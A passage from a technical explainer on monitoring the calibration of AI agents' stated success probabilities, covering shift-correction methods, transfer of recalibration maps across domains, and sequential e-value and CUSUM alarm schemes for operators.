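4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose an agent relies on the favourable sign from the earlier example, which appears on 80% of successes and 20% of failures. It says 0.8 with the sign and 0.2 without it. The base rate of success was 50% on the held-out tasks. If it falls to 20% on live tasks, the agent says 0.8 on 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of them, down from 50% of the held-out tasks.

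The average live statement is 0.39, so the procedure's first new estimate of the base rate is 39%. Correcting the statements to that rate and averaging again gives 32%, the next round gives 28%, and the estimates settle at the true 20%. At that base rate, a stated 0.8 becomes 0.50 and a stated 0.2 becomes 0.06.

The procedure assumes label shift and also assumes that the statements were calibrated on the old tasks. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) points out that the calibration must be complete for the estimate to reach the true rate, and that the classifier must be reasonably accurate. Later work rarely mentions the accuracy requirement. In an extreme case, an agent that states 0.6 on every task would keep stating 0.6 after any change in the base rate, so its statements contain no information about the new rate.

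The choice of recalibration map also matters here, because a procedure that repeatedly averages the predictions depends on that average being right. On a set of images, *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* found that average predictions still differed systematically from the true shares after temperature scaling. Adding constants that move predictions up or down, as b does in Platt scaling, reduced this error significantly.

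### The same live data, different success rates

An operator who sees only that the agent now states 0.8 on 32% of tasks can't tell which correction to use, because two different changes could produce the same statements. People may be sending fewer promising tasks, each with the same chance of success as before. Or the base rate of success may have fallen, so that a task that looks promising is less likely to succeed than it was.

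| Explanation | Success rate at 0.8 | Success rate at 0.2 | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 80% | 20% | 39% |
| Label shift | 50% | 6% | 20% |
| Concept shift | anything from 0 to 100% | anything from 0 to 100% | anything from 0 to 100% |

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, give a similar example and prove the general result behind it. We can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data only if our assumptions about the shift allow just one possible relation between inputs and outcomes. A method that is right under covariate shift will therefore be wrong under label shift, and vice versa.

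Afrin and Shihab prove that no method using only old outcomes and ungraded live tasks can guarantee a calibration error below 1/4. Suppose all live tasks look exactly alike, and their true success rate is either 1/4 or 3/4. The method receives the same data in both cases, so it must return the same probability q. Its calibration error is |q − 1/4| in one case and |q − 3/4| in the other. These errors add up to at least 1/2, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more.

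The best choice is q = 1/2, which is wrong by 1/4 either way. More ungraded tasks wouldn't reduce this error, because they would look the same in both cases. The same argument applies to any two rates, and the unavoidable error is half the difference between them. If the operator has good reason to believe that the success rate is still between 75% and 85%, stating 0.80 risks an error of at most 5 percentage points. But that reason has to come from knowledge of the tasks and tools, not from the ungraded data.

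A small number of graded tasks can distinguish covariate shift from label shift when the expected success rates differ this much. In the table, the success rate at a stated 0.8 is 80% under covariate shift and 50% under label shift. In 20 graded tasks at 0.8, we would expect about 16 successes under covariate shift and 10 under label shift. Choosing the explanation whose expected count is closer to the observed count would be right about nine times in ten.

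### Estimating drift without outcomes

Despite these limits, methods that need no labels (known outcomes) for live tasks can work well on the shifts that occur in practice. Garg and colleagues propose one called Average Thresholded Confidence. It sets a threshold so that the share of held-out stated probabilities above it equals the held-out success rate, then estimates live success as the share of live stated probabilities above the same threshold. For example, suppose an agent completes 70% of its held-out tasks, and 70% of its stated probabilities for those tasks are above 0.62. If only 55% of its stated probabilities for live tasks are above 0.62, the estimated live success rate is 55%.

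On a range of image and language datasets, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The classifiers tested had finely graded confidence scores, but if agents favour a few round numbers, there may be no threshold that splits their statements in the right place.

The estimate also changes only if the agent's stated probabilities change. When the redesigned website breaks the booking tool, the agent keeps stating the same probabilities, so the estimate stays at 70% however many bookings fail.

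Some methods use agreement between models or between repeated answers as evidence of accuracy. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that agreement can rise under shift even when the predictions are consistently wrong. Agreement can be a poor guide to accuracy, as with the three coding models, which agreed on 87% of their forecasts but were right on only 13% of those.

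Agreement is still useful in some settings. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrates confidence from agreement instead of graded answers. When the method was tested on languages not used for calibration, its expected calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the raw probabilities the models assigned to their own words. But the method's formal guarantee doesn't hold when the test data differ from the calibration data in this way. One version did worse than the raw probabilities when it was calibrated on one set of mathematics problems and tested on another, apparently because the relation between probability and agreement had changed.

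*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) reports a much worse failure in a probe that reads a model's internal states to judge whether the model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. The probe's expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.10 and 0.14 on familiar data and 0.81 on an outside benchmark. On that benchmark, its judgements were right 14% of the time with the cut-off carried over from the familiar data, and 87% of the time with a cut-off chosen on the benchmark itself.

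Correction without labels couldn't fix this. A base-rate estimator of the kind considered there uses the share of cases above the cut-off, and the cut-off itself was wrong. Temperature scaling doesn't change which cases fall on each side of a fixed cut-off. Even correction with labels made accuracy slightly worse where the base rate had not changed.

A clear change in the distribution of stated probabilities gives an operator good reason to grade more live tasks, though seeing no change is only weak evidence that the agents are still calibrated.

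### Moving a correction to a new kind of work

Afrin and Shihab tested whether recalibration maps still work when the task changes. They had 13 models each read a question, a reference answer and another model's answer, then rate how correct the other model's answer was from 0 to 1. The questions came from eight domains, including school mathematics, programming, summarisation and reading comprehension, with 40 questions in each.

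In each transfer, they fitted a map for one judge on one domain and tested it on another. Eight small judges and 56 ordered pairs of the eight domains gave 448 primary transfers. Five more judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, added 280. Repeating the test with the eight small judges on answers from a second model added 448, for a total of 1,176.

The accuracy gap, the difference between the shares of correct answers in the old and new domains, only weakly predicted how well a map would transfer. In the primary transfers, the gap's correlation with the change in Brier score after Platt scaling was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. With answers from the second model, the correlation was 0.09. Computing the gap from the same labels as the Brier scores would have raised the first correlation to 0.44, making the gap look much more useful.

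The accuracy gap between domains can mislead. Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 0.25 to half of the answers and 0.75 to the other half, and is calibrated in the old domain. In a new domain, the answers given 0.75 might be right only 25% of the time, and those given 0.25 might be right 75% of the time. Accuracy is 50% in both domains, so the gap is zero, but every stated probability is off by 0.5 in the new domain.

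The table gives results for the 448 primary transfers. A negative change is an improvement on the judges' uncorrected statements, and a transfer counts as made worse if the correction raised the Brier score.

| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, old domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| The same with importance weights | −0.052 | 34% |
| The same with the base-rate adjustment | +0.023 | 49% |
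| Temperature scaling, old domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling, 16 labels from the new domain | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling, 16 labels from the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |

Platt scaling did badly partly because its slope was almost zero in a fifth of the fits. In those cases, it gave nearly every answer the same probability, which was close to the success rate in the old domain but could be far from the rate in the new one.

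The good results for temperature scaling need some caution. The uncorrected statements had an average Brier score of 0.414, much worse than the 0.25 from always saying 0.5. Temperature scaling can bring any judge close to 0.25 just by pulling its probabilities towards 0.5, so it will rarely harm judges this poor. The best correction in the table reached 0.243. The 9% also comes from fewer separate cases than the 448 transfers. The map doesn't depend on the old domain, so there are only 64 different combinations of judge and new domain, and the correction made six of them worse.

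Transferring a correction from one domain to another was riskier for the stronger judge. Four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters had an uncorrected Brier score of 0.299 (lower is better), and Platt scaling fitted on the old domain made 55% of transfers worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232. Platt scaling fitted on the old domain raised its score by 0.052 on average, while fitting on 16 labels from the new domain lowered it by the same amount and didn't worsen it in any domain. One strong judge isn't enough to establish a trend, but a correction learned elsewhere seems unlikely to help an agent that is already fairly well calibrated.

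Importance weighting made no difference because the domains hardly overlapped. The classifier separated old questions from new ones almost perfectly, so it rated every old question as about equally unlike the new ones. After capping and rescaling, the weights were nearly equal. The method did work in a simulation with enough overlap, where weighting lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256.

The base-rate adjustment also helped in a simulation of pure label shift, but it was the only method that made results worse on average in the real transfers. It had only 16 ungraded scores per transfer, but a change from mathematics questions to summaries also alters much more than the base rate.

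Afrin and Shihab also built a certificate, a test that rejects a map when the labels prove that its calibration error exceeds a tolerance. The test subtracts three quantities from the accuracy gap: the change between domains in the average corrected statement, the map's average error in the old domain, and an allowance for sampling error. In simulated populations with a tolerance of 0.10, it detected 13% of the failing maps with 1,024 labels and none with 256 or fewer. It rejected no maps in the real experiment, which had 16 labels per domain.

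The allowance explains most of this. With 1,024 labels from each domain and six candidate maps, the allowance is 0.33, so the gap has to exceed 43 points before the certificate can reject a map. An operator with that many labels would do better to compare the average corrected probability directly with the success rate in the new domain. By the mean-gap bound given earlier, the difference is a lower limit on the calibration error, and with 1,024 labels its margin of error is only about 3 points.

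All these judges had a reference answer when they graded other models' answers, and most were small models. An agent forecasting its own success has a harder task. The prompt also asked how correct an answer was, which differs slightly from asking how likely it was to be correct. Each test used only 24 answers, so the averages are much more reliable than the result of any single transfer.

The advice to collect labels from the new setting probably applies to agents too. When Cao applied an outcome predictor to agents it had not seen, the large errors were concentrated in two cases. That is a reason to check every new agent before relying on it, since a good average over earlier agents wouldn't reveal an exception.

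### Tasks that never produce an outcome

Once an agent is deployed, the record contains its outcomes only for tasks it was given. Suppose an operator gives the agent a task only if the agent states at least a 0.7 probability of success, and people do the rest. The agent states 0.5 on 400 of the next 1,000 tasks. It might have completed 80% of those, but the operator can't learn this from the record, so people will keep doing tasks that the agent could have been given. If the operator fits a recalibration map to the record, any correction below 0.7 is a guess, because the record has no outcomes in that range.

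The operator can fix this by delegating a random share of the remaining tasks anyway and grading the results. If the operator delegates 10% of the 400 and the agent completes 32 of those 40, its estimated success rate on tasks where it states 0.5 is 80%, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. That is precise enough to show that 0.5 is much too low. Where a failure would do serious harm, the agent can work on a copy of the system while a person does the real job.

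The 40 tasks need extra weight in any figure for the whole workload, because each represents ten. Suppose the agent completed 540 of the 600 tasks above the cut-off. The unweighted total is 572 successes in 640 tasks, or 89%. Counting each of the 40 tasks ten times gives 860 in 1,000, or 86%.

Calibration compares tasks at the same stated probability, so a cut-off on that probability doesn't bias the record above the cut-off. Other kinds of selection do bias it. Suppose a manager also holds back tasks that look hard. At a stated 0.8, the agent would complete 90% of the easy-looking tasks and 50% of the hard-looking ones, and the two are equally common. Its true success rate at 0.8 is 70%, but the record shows 90%, so an agent that is overconfident by 10 points looks underconfident by 10. The random share can reveal this only if it is drawn from all the tasks that people held back, including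 those with high stated probabilities.

Outcomes can also be missing after delegation, for example when a customer never reports whether a repair worked. If the operator picks 100 tasks at random but can grade only 85, of which 68 succeeded, the success rate among graded tasks is 80%. The rate for all 100 could be from 68%, if every ungraded task failed, to 83%, if every one succeeded. Finding a few of the 15 missing outcomes would narrow that range more reliably than drawing 15 replacement tasks, which might leave out the same kinds of customer.

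## How can calibration be monitored as outcomes arrive?

An operator can keep a running total of the evidence against each agent's stated probabilities and raise an alarm when the total reaches a fixed level. If an agent states a probability of 0.8 but succeeds 60% of the time, this test needs about 30 graded tasks to detect the overconfidence. A calibrated agent has at most a 5% chance of ever triggering the alarm, however long the monitoring lasts.

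### Why a daily test fails

An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time someone runs it. Running one on each day's outcomes for a year gives about 18 false alarms (365 × 0.05) for a perfectly calibrated agent. The chance of at least one false alarm passes 50% after two weeks.

Retesting the whole record each day produces fewer false alarms than independent daily tests would, because each day's record overlaps heavily with the last. But the chance of at least one false alarm keeps rising as long as testing continues. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) point out in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* that the classical tests are valid only if the evaluation period is fixed in advance. Monitoring a live agent has no natural end date.

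### A test by betting

The alternative treats the test as a series of fair bets against the agent. The operator starts with a total of 1 and, after each task, multiplies it by

1 − (Y − P),

where Y is the outcome (1 or 0) and P is the stated probability. At a stated 0.8, a success multiplies the total by 0.8 and a failure multiplies it by 1.8. One success followed by two failures gives 0.8 × 1.8 × 1.8 = 2.6.

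If the agent's true chance of success is P, the expected multiplier is P × P + (1 − P) × (1 + P) = 1, so the bet is fair. Suppose the operator stops as soon as the total reaches 20. Stopping early can't make a fair game profitable, so the expected total is at most 1. Since the total is never negative, 20 times the chance of reaching 20 can't exceed 1, so that chance is at most 5%. This result is called Ville's inequality. Statisticians call each multiplier an e-value, meaning a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true.

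The total tends to grow if the agent is overconfident enough. For an agent that says 0.8 and succeeds 60% of the time, its logarithm rises per task by an average of

0.6 × ln 0.8 + 0.4 × ln 1.8 ≈ 0.10.

Reaching 20 requires a rise of ln 20 ≈ 3.0, which takes about 30 tasks, or about two days at 100 graded tasks a week.

Detecting a smaller error requires a smaller bet. If the agent succeeds 75% of the time, the total above tends to shrink and may never reach 20. The operator can reduce the bet by putting a stake s in front of the bracket, which makes the multiplier 1 − s(Y − P). With s = 0.3, the total grows and reaches 20 after about 400 tasks. An operator who doesn't know what size of error to expect can run several stakes side by side and average their totals. As Valentin notes, an average of e-values is itself an e-value, so the alarm level stays at 20.

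These bets detect only overconfidence. To detect underconfidence, the operator reverses the sign and multiplies a second total by 1 + s(Y − P). With s = 0.5 and a stated probability of 0.8, a success multiplies this total by 1.1 and a failure by 0.6. The average of the two totals detects both errors, but one total must reach almost 40 to bring the average to 20. That lengthens the wait for the agent that succeeds 60% of the time from 30 tasks to about 36. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time, the second total takes about 106 tasks to reach 40.

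An agent may also be overconfident when it says 0.9 and underconfident when it says 0.5. A single total would mix the two errors, so it is safer to keep a separate total for each range of stated probabilities and average the totals.

The 5% limit assumes that each stated probability is right given all the earlier outcomes. The earlier example of 100 tasks that share one database breaks this assumption. There is a 20% chance that the database is down, in which case six failures in a row take the total to 34 and set off a false alarm. An operator who knows about such a shared cause can count the affected tasks as one.

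### Changes that come late

A total that starts on the first day is slow to detect a later change. While an agent that says 0.8 remains calibrated, the natural logarithm of its total falls by about 0.06 per task, so after 1,000 tasks the total is typically around 10⁻²⁶. If the success rate then drops to 60%, the total has to rise from that low value before it can trigger the alarm. This takes about 630 tasks, compared with 30 if the total had started when the rate dropped.

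One remedy is to start a new total at every task and combine them. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, gives the total that starts at task k a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)). These weights (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to 1, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is still at most 5%. The operator doesn't have to store all the totals, because one line updates their weighted sum:

new sum = multiplier × (old sum + weight of the newest start).

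For the bet above, this would detect the change at 1,000 tasks about 170 tasks later. A total that starts at that point has a weight of about one in a million, but the time to an alarm depends on the logarithm of the level, so the small weight adds only about 140 tasks.

Another remedy is to give every start the same weight. This reacts faster to late changes, but it no longer limits the chance of an eventual false alarm to 5%. Instead, it guarantees a minimum average run length, which is the expected number of tasks before a false alarm. With an alarm level of 10,000, that average is at least 10,000 tasks.

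### Alarms for many agents

If 20 calibrated agents each have up to a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm could reach 64% when their outcomes are independent. Raising the alarm level for each agent from 20 to 20 × 20 = 400 lowers the overall chance to at most 5%, whether or not the outcomes are independent. Since ln 400 is twice ln 20, the agent that says 0.8 and succeeds 60% of the time is caught after about 60 tasks instead of 30.

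Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, study this rule and a less strict one, in which evidence about several agents can lower the level for all of them. With 20 agents, the less strict rule flags one agent if its total reaches 400, two if both totals reach 200, or four if all four reach 100. Reaching 100 takes about 45 tasks. If each total starts only once, the less strict rule keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged agents at or below 5%. It suits an operator who will investigate every flagged agent and can accept an occasional false alarm.

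Monitors with a finite average run length can't give the same guarantee. Dandapanthula and Ramdas show that if no agent ever changes, such a monitor will still raise an alarm eventually, and every alarm it raises will be false. This holds even if the first alarm takes 10,000 tasks on average. They propose limiting the error in proportion to the expected length of monitoring.

Suppose an operator monitors 20 agents for 1,000 tasks each, gives every start the same weight and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm in that time. The level is then 20 × 1,000 / 0.05 = 400,000. The bet reaches this level within about 130 tasks after an agent's success rate drops to 60%, however late the drop comes.

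*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, a review of the field, warns that some methods for limiting the share of alarms that are false respond slowly to late changes because their thresholds rise over time. Operators should therefore compare how long each method takes to detect a change that follows months of normal work.

### A changed mix or changed agents

A pooled calibration gap can change because the agents changed or, as with agents A and B earlier, because the work moved between them. If v is an agent's share of the tasks and g is its average stated probability minus its success rate, the pooled gap is the sum of v × g. Its change splits exactly into two parts:

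change in pooled gap = Σ (change in v) × (average g) + Σ (average v) × (change in g),

where each average is taken over the old and new values. The first sum is the effect of the mix and the second is the effect of changes within agents.

| | Share in March | Gap in March | Share in April | Gap in April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 60% | 2 points | 40% | 2 points |
| Second agent | 40% | 12 points | 60% | 17 points |
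| Pool | | 6 points | | 11 points |

The mix effect is −0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 14.5 = 2.5 points. The effect within agents is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 points. Half of the rise therefore comes from giving the second agent more work, and only the other half requires a new correction.

The two effects can also cancel out. If the second agent's share had fallen to 27% while its gap rose to 17 points, the pooled gap would have stayed at 6 points, and monitoring only the pool would have missed both changes.

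A change within an agent may occur because its success rate has shifted on all tasks, or because its stated probabilities have become worse at separating successes from failures. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, distinguishes these causes by looking at which cases had the outcome, given how many did.

Suppose an agent states a 0.9 probability of success on one task and 0.5 on another, and exactly one of them succeeds. The stated odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, so the chance that the first task was the one that succeeded is 9 / (9 + 1) = 90%. If both tasks became harder and the odds of each halved, the chance would be 4.5 / (4.5 + 0.5), still 90%. If the stated probabilities were unrelated to the outcomes, it would be 50%. A test based on this chance therefore ignores any constant shift in log-odds and detects only other changes in the relation between statements and outcomes.

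Xu tried this on American mortgages, with models that predict which borrowers will repay early. One model was retrained every January and the other was frozen in 2015. In data from 2016 to 2025, a monitor of the overall level raised an alarm for both models in January 2018, but a test for a weakened relation raised none for either. A more sensitive rule, which tests for any change in the relation, signalled a weakening for the frozen model in April 2018 and a strengthening for the retrained one in August 2019.

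Changing the constant in the recalibration map is enough to correct a shift in level, but a weaker relation between stated probabilities and outcomes is a reason to review the model. Monthly AUROC is a poor way to tell these apart, because in the same data about 70% of its month-to-month variance for the retrained model could arise with no change in the relation.

### Three monitors in tests

Farran's PITMonitor tests for any change in the pattern of a model's errors. It converts each outcome to its position within the predicted distribution, ranks that position among all the earlier ones, and uses a betting test to check whether the ranks have stopped being evenly spread. Farran tested it on 10,000 simulated data streams in which a neural network predicted a numerical quantity rather than success or failure. Each stream had 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after it.

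PITMonitor raised a false alarm in 3.8% of the streams and detected the change in the other 96.2%. The average delay was 77 cases for a sudden change, 189 for a gradual one and 1,919 for one that began in a small part of the data and spread. An older method, ADWIN, did better on all of these measures, with false alarms in 0.9% of the streams and average delays of 27, 27 and 115 cases, respectively. But ADWIN has no guaranteed limit on its false-alarm rate over a longer stream. Four of the other methods raised false alarms in about 90% or more of the streams.

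PITMonitor can't replace the betting test, because it doesn't detect errors that stay constant. It would never flag an agent that has always been overconfident by 30 points, but it might flag one whose calibration suddenly improved. Its advantage is estimating when a change happened, to within about 1 case on average for sudden changes and 7 for gradual ones.

*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) uses a CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, a tool from factory quality control, to monitor calibration from yes-or-no outcomes. The chart's running sum is, in effect, the logarithm of a betting total. It restarts at zero whenever it would turn negative, so a long period of good calibration doesn't delay the detection of later miscalibration. At each step, the method simulates outcomes for a calibrated forecaster to decide how high the sum may go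 before the chart signals a problem.

In simulations with a false-alarm rate of one in 200 per step, calibrated forecasts triggered a false alarm after 205 to 234 steps on average. The miscalibrated forecasts either stated odds that were half or twice the true odds, or were too extreme or not extreme enough. With one outcome per step, the chart detected them after 28 to 43 steps on average. This is fast for a moderate error, since a stated 80% corresponds to a true rate of 67% when the true odds are half the stated odds. However, each chart was designed to detect the exact error present. The false-alarm rate is also too high for a population, since 20 calibrated agents would produce one false alarm among them for about every ten tasks each agent completed.

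Franck and colleagues then tested the chart on an image classifier that gave the probability that a picture showed a vehicle rather than an animal, and that had been trained without birds or planes. The chart gave no signal for 3,500 pictures, then signalled 32 steps after birds and planes began to make up half of the pictures. In a comparison run where training had included every kind of picture, it raised no false alarm in 7,500 pictures. Two of four one-sided charts missed the change because they were designed to detect a different kind of error, so an operator who can't predict how an agent will fail should run several charts.

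Valentin tested an e-value monitor on a simulated robot that estimated its own position but didn't account for a steady drift. The monitor checked whether the robot's 90% ranges contained its true position 90% of the time. Valentin ran the simulation 20 times at each of three levels of drift, with 500 steps per run. The monitor raised alarms in none of the runs at the lowest level, 3 at the middle level and 9 at the highest. Half of the alarms at the highest level came by about step 143.

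The quiet runs at the lowest drift level don't measure the false-alarm rate of a calibrated forecaster, because the robot still drifted in them, though Valentin reads them as a sign that false alarms are under control. Even 20 quiet runs would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 14%. The monitor also missed the largest drift in 11 of 20 runs, which shows that a test with a guarantee against false alarms can still miss many real errors.

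None of these three tests involved AI agents. The closest work on agents, *E-valuator* (2025), uses e-values to judge whether a single attempt is failing while it is still running. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that the method compares how likely a series of verifier scores would be in a failed attempt and in a successful one. It has to learn both likelihoods from earlier attempts, so its guarantee depends on that data. The calibration bet doesn't need this step, because the stated probability is itself the success rate being tested. *CELEUS* (2026) applies e-values to a language model that stays fixed throughout the evaluation, so it doesn't have to handle change over time.

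*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that deployed models need tests of this kind because users adapt to earlier answers, tools create feedback loops and providers update the models. These conditions are good reasons to try the methods on agents, but they also make outcomes less independent than they were in the simulations.

### What a monitoring plan fixes in advance

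A proposal from medicine shows how to write these choices down before the data arrive. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the American regulator had a plan for monitoring after release. They propose treating monitoring as a set of formal tests. The plan states each hypothesis, the largest acceptable drop in performance, the permitted error rates and the smallest subgroup worth examining. It also sets the order of the tests, which first check for changes in the data, then check the model's performance, and finally look for the patients most affected.

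Dolin and colleagues exclude language models and say their framework doesn't yet cover agents, but most of the plan still applies to them. The table shows an example for 20 agents.

| The plan fixes | Example for agents |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis and tolerance | The true success rate is no more than 5 points below the stated probability |
| False alarms | At most a 5% chance of any, over all 20 agents |
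| Error to detect | An agent that says 0.8 and succeeds 60% of the time, within about 120 graded tasks |
| Groups | One total for each agent |
| Outcomes | A random 5% of tasks, each graded after 30 days |
| Response | Who investigates, and which results people check by hand meanwhile |

To allow for the tolerance, the operator subtracts 0.05 from each stated probability before betting. At a stated probability of 0.8, a success then multiplies the total by 0.75 and a failure multiplies it by 1.75. This roughly doubles the time to an alarm, from 60 tasks with the exact test to the 120 shown in the table.

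Dolin and colleagues test performance only after finding a change in the data, which saves effort when the data are complicated and correct answers are scarce. This order needs to change for agents, because an agent that was overconfident from the start shows no change, and a test on complicated data can easily miss a change that does occur. The calibration bet needs only the stated probability and the outcome of each task, so the operator can run it all the time.

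### Slow outcomes, rare agents and silent updates

Late outcomes cause false alarms if failures arrive sooner than successes. Suppose customers report a failed repair within a day, but the operator counts a repair as successful only after 30 days without a complaint. In the first month, every recorded outcome is a failure, and six failures at a stated 0.8 are enough to trigger an alarm. The operator can prevent this by waiting 30 days before adding any task to the total, whatever its outcome. This delays a genuine alarm by a month, so it helps to also watch a faster but less reliable sign, such as a surge in complaints. Waiting doesn't solve the separate problem of outcomes that never arrive.

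Even a good test is slow for a rarely used agent. With two graded tasks a week and an alarm level of 400, the test takes about 30 weeks to catch an agent that states 0.8 and succeeds 60% of the time. If five such agents run on the same model, the operator can also keep one total for all their tasks. An error shared by all five would take about six weeks to find, although opposite errors could cancel. The operator can give a rarely used but important agent a larger share of the 5% allowance. If that agent gets 1% and the others share the remaining 4%, its alarm level falls from 400 to 100.

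When a provider announces a new version, the operator should treat it as a new agent and start a new total at 1. Otherwise, a good record from the old version would delay an alarm about the new one. If each version gets its own 5% allowance, though, false alarms will accumulate over many versions. Farran's weights solve this too, by giving the first version half of the 5%, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and so on.

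When updates are unannounced, the operator has to rely on totals that restart. The operator could then compare PITMonitor's estimate of when a change happened with the dates of known changes to the model, the tools and the grader. Rerunning a fixed set of tasks every month also helps, because changes in what customers request can't affect the success rate on those tasks.

### What to do after an alarm

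After an alarm, the operator should first regrade a sample of recent tasks by hand, because a faulty grader can set off the alarm when the agent is working normally. Until that is done, people should check the agent's results more often. A total of 5 is a reasonable point to start grading more tasks, before the total reaches the alarm level, because a calibrated agent has at most a 20% chance of ever reaching 5.

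A later fall in the total doesn't cancel the alarm. In another of Valentin's tests, on a year of temperature forecasts, the evidence of overconfidence passed 20 between about day 100 and day 150 and then fell. According to *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023), a falling e-value may mean that the forecasts are calibrated again or that they are now miscalibrated in a different way.

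If the grades are right, the next step is to find the cause. Franck and colleagues advise against simply recalibrating and carrying on, since the alarm may come from a new model version or a kind of case that is new to the model. Depending on the cause, the remedy may be to fit a separate calibration map for a new kind of task or to repair a broken tool.

If a lasting change in the success rate caused the alarm, the operator can refit the recalibration map and start a new total for the corrected probabilities. The new map should use outcomes from after the alarm, because the ones that triggered it are a biased sample. For example, at a stated probability of 0.8, an alarm on the tenth task requires seven failures, so the recorded success rate is 30% even if the agent's true rate is 60%.

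If the agent's stated probabilities no longer separate successes from failures, a new calibration map can't fix that, so the operator should stop using the probabilities to decide which results to check. The operator should also stop if alarms keep returning after each refit, because the success rate is then changing faster than the operator can collect outcomes to correct for it.
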